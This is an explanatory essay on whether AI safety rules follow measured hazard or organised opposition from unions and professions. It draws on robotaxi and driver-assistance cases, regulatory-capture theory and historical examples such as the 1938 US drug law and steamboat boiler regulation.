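# Who presses for AI safety rules where no union, profession or established firm stands to lose

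## What is being compared: safety rules, hazards and organised opponents

Governments have written strict safety rules for some uses of artificial intelligence and none for others. A safety rule is a binding law, regulation or permit condition whose stated purpose is to prevent injury or other serious harm, which excludes companies' voluntary promises. The two most common explanations for the difference are that lawmakers may be responding to the hazard, meaning the harm that a use of AI causes or could cause, or to people whose income the technology threatens. If the second explanation is right, a dangerous product that takes nobody's job can go a long time without rules. Other scholars put more weight on advocates and on regulators who already have the power to act.

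Automated driving contains both situations. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human responsible for the driving, so they compete directly with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who have fought back. In 2026 the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the change followed a meeting between a state official and labour leaders, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Bills on autonomous vehicles have also failed in seven other states, including Maryland and Oregon, and Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) credits unions with blocking legislation in many places.

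Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes a car but requires a human to supervise. Carmakers put it in private cars whose owners would have been driving anyway, so no trade or union loses work to it. But people do die in crashes where it is switched on. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's own report to the federal regulator marked the system as engaged. That means it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, not that it caused the crash. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more such cases.

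It matters which explanation is right. If rules go where opposition is strongest, hazardous products that displace nobody may stay unregulated, and products safer than the ones they replace may stay off the market because they displace someone. If rules go where the hazard is greatest, union hostility has little effect on which products are regulated, and anyone worried about an AI product that no organised group opposes can expect regulation to follow as evidence of harm builds.

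### Why the few organise and the many do not

Road users far outnumber taxi drivers, but they usually do not take part in political fights over road safety. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), restates the argument that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because they benefit from a law whether or not they helped to win it.

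Suppose a rule is worth $10 million in total to the people it helps, and a campaign to win it costs $200,000. If ten firms share the benefit equally, each gains $1 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $800,000 ahead. If a million road users share it, each gains $10, and nobody would spend $200,000 for that. A collection of 20 cents a head would cover the campaign and leave everyone $9.80 better off. But the collection fails because each road user can see that one person's 20 cents will not decide the matter, and that the rule, if it comes, will protect people whether or not they paid.

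A group of *n* identical members gains from a campaign whenever the total benefit *B* exceeds the cost *C*. A single member gains from paying for it alone only if *B*/*n* exceeds *C*, and *B*/*n* shrinks as the group grows. The collective action problem arises when *B* exceeds *C* but *B*/*n* does not.

This does not yet explain unions, which are large. The same $10 million spread over 70,000 drivers is about $143 each, so none of them would fund a campaign either. Olson argues that large groups hold together when they have "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have often made membership a condition of employment. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer certification, referrals, insurance and professional publications. Such bodies therefore start with an advantage when a new technology arrives. A union formed to bargain over wages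 already has dues, staff and lawyers, and can use them against driverless cars at little extra cost. Victims of future crashes have no such organisation, and do not yet know who they are.

Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, that prediction is too strong. For example, in May 2026 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit with five million members, filed comments asking for fuller public reporting of driver-assistance crashes. This exception fits the theory fairly well, since members get product tests and ratings for joining, and the lobbying is a by-product. Olson also allowed that able leadership can sometimes organise a large group, usually after a long time.

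### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's argument predicts who will organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used a similar distinction to predict what kind of politics a policy will produce. He sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits each fall on a few people or on many. In the late 1970s Wilson sent students into government agencies, partly to test capture theory, the view that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes the project, which became a book of that name in 1980. The AI examples below are additions to Wilson's scheme.

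| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | *Interest-group politics.* A compulsory human operator in every driverless truck: drivers gain, the firms that make the trucks pay. | *Entrepreneurial politics.* Crash reporting for driver assistance: everyone on the road gains, carmakers pay. |
| **Costs fall on many** | *Client politics.* A rule that only licensed people may give legal or medical advice: the profession gains, clients pay. | *Majoritarian politics.* Limits on heavy use of chatbots: users gain in health and skill, and pay in convenience. |

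The Teamsters, the American union that represents UPS drivers among others, want a national standard requiring human operators for self-driving vehicles, as Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025) reported. Both sides of that fight have money and staff. In client politics only the beneficiaries do, which is why classic examples include spending on rivers and harbours that enriches one district at everybody's expense. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several groups that could seek such protection from AI, including lawyers, the healthcare industry, schools and universities, and media companies.

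Entrepreneurial politics is named after the policy entrepreneur, who may be a legislator, a campaigner or a body like Consumer Reports. Since the beneficiaries will not organise themselves, the entrepreneur has to take up their cause and get a law passed. Addiction and the loss of skills, which *Brainrot* (2026) treats as overlooked risks of AI, fit the majoritarian case because neither harm singles out a group that could easily organise around it.

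That last example fits its cell badly, though, because a chatbot company that earns its money from heavy use would lose a lot from the limits, which moves the case into the entrepreneurial cell. Nearly every AI safety rule concentrates costs in this way, because a small number of firms supply the technology and bear the cost of regulating it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws the comparison that Olson would, that a regulated company has a very large stake in a new law and each voter a small one. So the contest over AI safety rules mostly happens in the top row of the table, and cases differ in who is on the other side from the developers. Sometimes it is an incumbent, meaning a workforce, a profession or an established firm that already earns its living from the work the AI would do, and sometimes it is only the public.

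Wilson's table has well-known weaknesses. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, passes on a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, which is normally the case with AI. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, objects that politics itself shapes who bears the costs and who benefits, so the distribution cannot be an independent cause. The chapter sorts cases by whether each side is *organised*, meaning that it understands its interests, can turn them into a practical programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. Organisation is easier to observe than a distribution of costs, and it is the better guide for AI.

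### Hazard, opposition and rule strength

Testing the two explanations requires measuring three things separately in each case.

**Hazard** has three parts: the rate of harm per unit of use, the worst plausible case, and the number of people exposed. The rate is the hardest to measure. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper on how many miles a self-driving car must cover before its record shows how safe it is. If human drivers cause, as a round figure, one death per 100 million miles, an equally deadly robotaxi would have a probability of *e* to the power −*m*/100 million of covering *m* miles without a death. That probability falls below 5 per cent only at about 300 million miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so analysts can compare injury rates much sooner.

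Exposure is easier to count for robotaxis than for driver assistance. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) gives more than 400,000 trips a week for the leading company. For driver assistance, the public record is poor on both exposure and crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, collects crash reports as an early warning of defects, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) acknowledges that the programme was not designed for normalised comparison. Manufacturers also learn of some crashes late. Consumer Reports notes that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another when federal investigators rang a month later. A list of fatal crashes therefore shows that the hazard exists, but not how large it is.

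A hazard can also rate high on one part and low on another. A car crash kills a handful of people at worst, at a rate that analysts can eventually estimate. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the feared worst case is far larger and there is no meaningful rate. Adding the three parts into one score would hide these differences, so it is better to report them side by side.

**Opposition** is measured by whether an organised body's members lose income to the AI use, and by what that body spends or does about it. The California Teamsters meet both tests. Bonk (2026) reports in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* that the union claims new state regulations could eventually cost around 400,000 jobs. The drivers behind the *Robotaxi Open Letter* also meet both tests, and their letter describes serious economic harm to the more than 30,000 for-hire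 drivers in Washington State. Consumer Reports counts as a policy entrepreneur because its members lose no income to driver assistance.

The income test does not depend on motive. A Teamsters official opposing a robotaxi bill in Washington, D.C. spoke of safer streets as well as drivers' livelihoods, and may well have meant both. Not all professions side with the incumbents, since some doctors argue for driverless cars on public-health grounds. Spending is also an imperfect guide to a group's power, because a group that politicians already fear may need to do very little. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, lists more fully what makes a group strong: the number of votes it can deliver, public sympathy for its message, its money, and whether its votes are in the right places.

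**Rule strength** runs from 0 to 4.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specific rule | Only general law applies |
| 1 | Reporting or disclosure | NHTSA's crash-reporting order |
| 2 | Duty of care or liability | A developer must take reasonable care and pay for harm if it does not |
| 3 | Prior approval | No operation until an authority grants a permit |
| 4 | Ban or compulsory human presence | The Teamsters' proposed national standard |

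The scale shows only order, so a 4 is not twice a 2. It scores the law in force, so the effect of a failed bill depends on what existing law says about robotaxis. If the law requires a human driver, defeating a bill to legalise robotaxis keeps the score at 4. If it doesn't cover them, defeating a bill can leave the vehicles running with hardly any rules. Some American cities already have robotaxis in test mode while officials are still drafting ordinances. Whether a rule is scored also depends on its stated purpose. The D.C. bill would tax robotaxis 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling, so that part is a traffic measure and is not scored.

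### Why pairs within one area are better evidence

It is hard to tell whether strict rules follow hazards or organised opponents by comparing medicine, transport, social media and other areas, because these areas differ in almost everything. Medical regulators, for example, required approval before sale long before anyone sold diagnostic AI, so a strict rule for a medical product may have nothing to do with current hazards or lobbying.

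Suppose, as a rough model, that rule strength is *R* = *aH* + *bO* + *A*, where *H* is hazard, *O* is opposition, and *A* stands for everything peculiar to the area: its statutes, its regulator, its history. Comparing two areas mixes the difference in *A* with the differences that matter. Comparing two uses within one area, under the same regulator, removes *A* altogether:

*R*₁ − *R*₂ = *a*(*H*₁ − *H*₂) + *b*(*O*₁ − *O*₂)

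If two AI uses are about equally hazardous, any difference in their rules is evidence about the effect of opposition. The most informative comparison is between two uses where the one with stronger opponents is less hazardous, because the two explanations, hazard and opposition, then predict opposite results.

Federal crash reporting is a small example of such a pair. NHTSA's order covers both driverless cars, which have organised opponents, and driver assistance, which has none. The duties for serious crashes are nearly identical. Companies must report within five days any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Driverless cars face some extra reporting of lesser crashes because, NHTSA says, their software does all the driving. The agency refused one commenter's request to drop driver assistance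 from the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade body, also wanted changes, and NHTSA left the order as it was. Both uses score 1, so at this regulator, for this kind of rule, the lack of a displaced trade made little difference.

Comparing one pair of products shows very little, and the method has its own problems. Hazards within an area are seldom equal. A person supervising the software can catch its mistakes, or can stop paying attention because it is usually right, and which effect is larger has to be measured. Opponents also choose which governments to press. Drivers' unions have put much of their effort into state and city governments, so a federal agency may treat two products alike while the states do not.

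## The case that safety rules follow organised opposition

Economists developed most of the theory behind the view that organised groups get the rules they want. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that regulation is a good like any other, which politicians sell to industries and occupations.

### What groups buy and why politicians sell

Stigler lists four ways a group can profit from the government's power to compel people. The government can pay the group a subsidy, keep new rivals out, hold back products that compete with its own, or fix its prices. Every new firm that enters the industry can claim a share of a subsidy, so a group with enough influence prefers to control who may enter. Stigler explains America's quotas on imported oil this way. The quotas cost the public about $5 billion a year. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash,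 but it would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

For AI, the relevant favour is usually protection from competing products. Stigler's examples include butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. The second example is close to a union today asking for a human operator in every truck, since the building unions were using a technical rule to hold off something that needed fewer workers.

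To explain why politicians supply regulation, Stigler compares voting with shopping. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can buy a train ticket that day, but a voter with the same preference can only choose between candidates every few years. Each candidate has positions on hundreds of other matters, and the voter has little reason to study any one of them. Industries study the one that concerns them. If a legislator refuses ten large industries their favours, all ten will work to elect somebody else, and the people who were spared the cost will mostly never know. Parties need votes and money, and an organised group can supply both. Stigler concludes that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". Some rules do hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but Stigler calls them exceptional and holds that the same theory explains them.

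Stigler's best evidence concerns a technology that threatened an incumbent. In the late 1920s trucks began to take short-distance freight from the railways, and by the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more. Serving a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road, but it does let the truck compete with the railway.

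Stigler then compared the weight limits across 48 states. If the railways had influenced them, limits should have been looser where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed poorly over long distances. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul. Limits were also looser where farmers, a powerful lobby, owned more trucks. Ten percentage points more well-surfaced road went with a limit about 2,600 pounds higher. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the founding study of the opposition view also suggests that limits responded partly to a real harm, although Stigler points out that states may have built good roads because trucks were valuable to them. Together the three measures account for half of the variation between states.

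Stigler's test on occupational licensing was less successful. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where its members were numerous and lived in cities. Nine of the 22 estimates, which covered 11 occupations, were statistically significant, and Stigler calls the results "not robust". Veterinarians were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and the states with the most livestock licensed vets later. This is relevant to AI because it suggests that an organised group of customers can delay a rule.

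### Why no group gets everything

Stigler's account can sound as if the highest bidder takes all. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into equations and reached a different answer. A politician in the model wants the largest possible majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of voters and *n* is the number who benefit from a rule. The probability that a beneficiary supports the politician in return is *f*, and the probability that someone who pays for the rule turns against the politician is *h*. Each further favour raises *f* by less than the last and raises *h* by more, so the politician stops before the beneficiaries have everything they want.

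An invented city council is deciding what share *s* of robotaxi trips to prohibit. Banning that share wins 100(2*s* − *s*²) thousand votes from drivers and their allies and loses 60*s*² thousand from passengers. A complete ban would gain 100,000 votes and lose 60,000, a net gain of 40,000. The council does best where extending the ban slightly would win as many votes as it lost. This happens when 200 − 200*s* = 120*s*, so *s* = 0.625 and the net gain is 62,500. The council would ban every trip if passengers ignored the issue, and none if the drivers could deliver no votes.

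Peltzman also argues that regulation should favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms. If that carries over to AI, displaced workers should win protection more easily in a recession.

The refinement makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Once the theory counts the public's votes, a frightening crash could raise the reward for a strict rule even if no union acted, and the result would look the same as a union victory. Peltzman also concedes that the model does not explain why governments have been slow to regulate many retail and manufacturing markets made up of small firms. For the AI question, the most important thing to explain is why some markets go without rules.

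### Bootleggers and Baptists

Groups that want protection from competition seldom ask for it openly. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such groups come to support safety rules. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules. Some feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of them.

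The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Politicians can point to the Baptists to justify the laws. Officials like the laws too, because a simple rule is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong. This suggests that such a coalition would produce AI rules that are easy to enforce, such as requiring a person in the driver's seat. An inspector can check that much more easily than whether the software drives well.

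Yandle says these coalitions do best when the public is already widely concerned. So organised opposition and hazard may work together, and a union's complaint about wages may go further when voters also worry about crashes. Incumbents sometimes do not need the moral partner. New York bars its state and local governments from using AI in ways that would displace government jobs, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank. That law openly protects jobs, so it does not count as a safety rule.

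In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with experience in several administrations, found the pattern everywhere, but also that the moral arguments that win can vary a great deal with the administration. If that is right, the Baptists are more than cover for the bootleggers, because the same self-interested group could win or lose depending on who is president.

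### The argument applied to AI

Drawing on these ideas, some writers on AI expect incumbents to use regulators against AI, while others expect AI companies to control their own regulation.

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, makes the argument about incumbents in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay published on Hyperdimensional in 2024. It concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division to guard against catastrophes from the most capable AI models. Ball asks what the division's staff would do if no catastrophe came. They would have little work and would want to show their worth. Meanwhile, parents might start teaching their children at home with AI. Enrolment in public schools would then fall, and the teachers' unions, among the strongest political forces in the state, would press legislators to act.

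The AI tutors would probably run on models that the division regulates, and the legislators would control the division's budget. The division would have no authority over teaching, but it could find a company's safety paperwork inadequate, demand internal records and sue. Legislators might then reward it with more staff and wider powers. Ball says any other well-connected group, such as doctors or lawyers, could take the teachers' place in this example.

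California never set up the division, so this remains a prediction, and the essay hedges nearly every step with "perhaps". One reader replied that having no agency could be worse, because when a scandal breaks, politicians will write new rules in a panic, and those rules will be broader and open to the same pressures. Ball's later paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that these groups have a legitimate right to advocate for their interests. It objects that a central regulator would give all of them a "legal chokepoint", and argues that elected legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

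Callander describes regulating AI companies as a race. Regulators mostly learn what harm a technology does by watching people use it. But as use grows, the industry also grows, and gains money, jobs and political influence. By the time a regulator knows the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop it. As a warning, Callander cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

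If learning and influence both depend only on the industry's size, slowing the industry down does not help, because it delays both equally. Weakening the link between size and influence would help, and Callander's remedies are mostly meant to do that. Legislators could give a particular agency authority over AI before the companies are strong. They could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with many workers and a sympathetic public.

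Companies can be expected to have an advantage because of what accounts record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that firms lobby against costs that appear in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that appear in no accounts. For example, a carmaker can total up what crash reporting costs, but a driver who avoids a crash because of it never learns that the reporting helped.

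Companies may also ask for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI systems, and Microsoft backed licensing soon afterwards. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), Yandle suspects that these companies are bootleggers, because established firms would help set the standards for everyone else. The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that many are sincere. It adds that founders of companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby against the rules that will keep them out. *Law Proofing the Future* says that big technology platforms in general help write the rules they call for and so "convert public fears into private moats".

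The best direct evidence on AI companies' influence supports the view that they push for weak rules more than the view that they seek rules to keep out competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, research and civil society. The most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems policymakers discuss. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

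Most of the experts feared that the companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought such barriers pointless when training a model already costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that the companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews show only what informed outsiders believed in early 2024. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed each expert a list of possible methods of influence before asking which ones mattered, and the United States had hardly any AI rules to capture at the time.

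If companies do set the agenda, we would expect them to draw attention away from hazards that come from selling more of the product. *Brainrot* makes a similar complaint about addiction and lost skills, and notes that corporate initiatives and technical research have shaped current AI safety priorities.

### What the two claims predict

People often use "regulatory capture" for both claims, but the claims are about different groups and can be true or false separately.

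| Claim | Where an organised group loses income | Where no organised group does |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents obtain rules against AI | Strict rules, though short of everything the group asks for | Few or weak rules, however large the hazard, until the technology begins to displace somebody |
| AI companies block or weaken their own rules | A contest that depends on which side is stronger | Weak rules, which get harder to strengthen as the industry grows |
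| Leading AI companies obtain rules that burden rivals | The companies and the incumbents may both support strict rules | Licences or costly duties that large developers support and small ones oppose |

In an area with no incumbents, the explanations in the top two rows both predict weak rules, so finding weak rules would not show which is right. Changes over time can help distinguish them. If rules are weak because the companies lack an organised opponent, they should stay weak while the industry is small and tighten when a workforce starts to lose income. If rules are weak because the companies are strong, the best chance for a strict rule comes early and shrinks over time, even if nobody loses a job.

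This also complicates the comparison of pairs within one area. If Callander is right, the rough model of rule strength needs a further term, *P*, for the political strength of the companies that supply the technology:

*R* = *aH* + *bO* − *cP* + *A*

Two uses of AI in the same area can come from companies of very different strength. In that case *P* does not cancel out, and a strict rule for one use may only mean that its maker was less able to fight the rule.

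### How well the argument holds up

The older evidence is weaker than its reputation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's figures also fit the view that states were protecting the public. States with long rail journeys may have had few people spread over a large area, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. States may have licensed occupations first in the places that most needed it. Events after 1971 also fit the theory poorly. Governments brought in environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed, and around 1980 the United States removed the entry barriers in trucking and air travel that Stigler had used as examples.

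The argument also cannot show that a particular rule is bad. Drivers who want to keep their jobs may still be right that a robotaxi is dangerous, and Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict. Workers may also know things that regulators need. Callander cites work showing that regulators struggle to get information about harms from AI developers, because developers hope to profit. Displaced workers, by contrast, know how the job goes wrong and have good reason to say so. Their testimony is useful, but they also have reason to exaggerate, so someone else still needs to measure the hazard.

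Groups can also gain from rules they did not bring about. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent, and small firms bore a disproportionate share of the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as an uncomfortable fit with Stigler's theory. But the law began as a measure to protect people's rights, and a rule with fixed costs usually favours large firms, whoever wrote it.

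A more serious problem is that the theory can be used to explain almost any outcome after the fact. Its supporters can credit a strict rule to incumbents and blame a weak one on companies that blocked something stronger. If the companies supported a strict rule, supporters of the theory can say they wanted protection from competitors, and if the companies opposed it and lost, that Peltzman's voters outweighed them. To avoid this, a researcher has to say in advance which group is organised and what it wants, and measure the group's strength by something other than whether it won.

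Some results would count against the claim that safety rules follow organised opposition from incumbents. One is a strict safety rule passed over developers' objections in an area where no organised group loses income. Another is a pair of uses in which the more hazardous one faces the stricter rule despite having no organised opponents. A third is organised opposition that forms or collapses without any change in the rules.

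One result in 2025 counts against the claim that AI companies block rules on themselves. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Cato Institute. According to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), Congress has rejected such a ban twice, and state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145. Those counts don't measure how strict the laws are, and they include laws on matters such as labelling political videos. The Senate vote is stronger evidence, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved to strike the ban, said it could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Many creators belong to unions and trade associations and stand to lose income to AI, so the vote is much weaker evidence against the claim than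 it first appears.

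## The case that safety rules follow harm and public alarm

Strict safety rules sometimes appear where no trade stood to gain from them, which theories of organised opposition struggle to explain. According to public interest theory, governments step in when markets fail to deal with a danger, so rules should follow the measured hazard. Another view is that governments respond to what the public fears, and the public may fear a small danger while ignoring a large one.

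### Dangers that markets do not price

Public interest theory starts from costs that fall on people outside a sale, which economists call externalities. Suppose a better sensor adds $200 to the price of a car with driver assistance and prevents, on average, $500 of crash damage over the car's life. If $400 of that damage would have fallen on other road users, the buyer saves only $100 and will not pay for the sensor, although it would save $300 overall. A rule requiring the sensor solves this problem. A rule can also help when buyers cannot judge a product.

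The theory predicts that rules will be strictest where the harm is large and the people who suffer it never agreed to it or could not see it coming. It does not predict rules for every dangerous activity. Mountaineering, for example, kills people, but climbers mostly know the risk and bear it themselves.

Balleisen and Moss (2009), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on regulation, recall that social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s often thought a market failure was reason enough for government to act. By the late 1970s many had turned to studying how governments fail, led in part by Stigler. Public interest theory was vulnerable because it justifies rules better than it explains them. It shows that requiring the sensor is a good idea, but not why legislators would vote for it despite the carmakers' lobbying. Public alarm could give them a reason.

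### From a disaster to a vote

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who thought that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately and that change becomes possible when they briefly come together. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others do not.

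The route from event to law can be divided into five steps. In Ballentine's account, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the American drug law of 1938 went through all five.

1. An event. In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.
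2. Coverage. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. Newspapers and radio stations carried the warning.
3. Blame. The company's owner denied responsibility, and selling an untested drug was in fact legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no case. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, publicly blamed the weakness of the law.
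4. A ready-made proposal. Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, but Congress was deadlocked.
5. A vote. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with both moving the bill through Congress and strengthening its drug provisions. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which is close to a 3 on the rule-strength scale.

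*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the death toll at 105, and USP puts it at 107. Just under six gallons of the medicine caused these deaths. Inspectors had recovered the rest long before Congress voted, so that hazard was over. Campbell pointed out that other drugs had been killing and blinding people for years without Congress acting, so public alarm explains the timing of the law better than the hazard does.

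These accounts mention no rival trade that wanted the law. ACSH, a science-advocacy group, says that mothers of the victims wrote to Roosevelt and that women's organisations campaigned for the bill. But Campbell's agency gained power from the law, so the push was not entirely disinterested.

### Steamboats, where the harm can be measured

The elixir killed people over a couple of months, so it cannot show whether lawmakers respond to rising and falling danger. Steamboats are a better test because *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates explosions, deaths and miles travelled on America's western rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860.

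In 1824 the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House considered a bill to outlaw high-pressure boilers, but the bill failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60. Congress paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boilers, but passed no rule. The institute recommended inspections and safety standards in 1836, and Congress ignored its advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House refused to pass it. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, while Invention & Technology's figures imply more than 180. The House then passed the first federal safety regulation.

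By then river travel had become much safer. Deaths from explosions fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830 to 0.47 in 1838 and 0.12 in 1852, when Congress passed a second law. Congress had imposed no rule in the most dangerous year. Langlois and colleagues conclude that perceived risk, not relative safety, matters for the origins of regulation. They quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than any calculation.

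But their own figures also allow a different reading. Traffic in 1838 was nearly twelve times what it had been in 1825. Multiplying the death rates by the miles travelled gives about 282 deaths in 1838, the most in any year of the series, followed by 256 in 1850 and 238 in 1852. Both laws came when total deaths were near their peak, even though travel had become safer per mile. Total deaths gave legislators good reason to act in 1838, more than the death rate did. The *Moselle* accounts for more than half of that year's deaths, so the effects of the shock and the harm are hard to separate.

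Alarm also did not guarantee a good law. Under the 1838 steamboat act, inspectors were paid $5 per inspection and had no criteria to apply. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on safety. The 1852 act required an annual pressure test and licensed engineers and pilots. Explosions per person-mile in 1853 were less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, and in 1860 they were still about 40 per cent below the trend.

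The boat owners got some of what they wanted in 1852. The government paid for inspections, as western owners had asked. At the owners' urging, Congress also dropped a provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. So even when deaths seem to be the reason a law exists, organised interests may have shaped part of what is in it.

### How a fear can outgrow its cause

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how public fear can be out of proportion to measured hazard. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each person who voices alarm gives others another example, and those who become alarmed in turn add more examples. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

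Public alarm persists because people who know little about a danger take other people's beliefs as evidence and keep quiet about their own doubts, since doubting a threat to children looks callous.

The first motive can mislead even careful people. Suppose a chemical is in fact safe, and residents take turns saying whether they think it is. Each has private evidence that is right two times in three, combines it with what earlier speakers said, and follows their own evidence in a tie. If the first two are both misled, the third should agree with them even if their own evidence points to safety, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. On these assumptions, a large group ends up agreeing on the wrong answer one time in five, even though pooling all its private evidence would almost always give the right one.

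Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. From 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who became president of the homeowners' association, went door to door and once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. People who questioned the health studies were accused of a cover-up. In 1980, when 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt federal action on waste sites, Congress passed the Superfund law and set aside $1.6 billion for five years. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that 6,000 samples showed no evidence of environmental contamination. Kuran and Sunstein, writing in 1999, thought nobody had proved that the site ever endangered anyone. Tobacco was then killing about 400,000 Americans a year and had prompted little beyond health warnings.

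An essay by David Moss and Mary Oey in Balleisen and Moss's book treats Superfund as a success because the press informed the public well enough for the general interest to beat special interests. The two accounts disagree about whether the law was wise, but both attribute it to an aroused public.

A cascade of public alarm can also take a product off the market without producing a rule. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. But shoppers had already stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from domestic sale before the EPA banned it.

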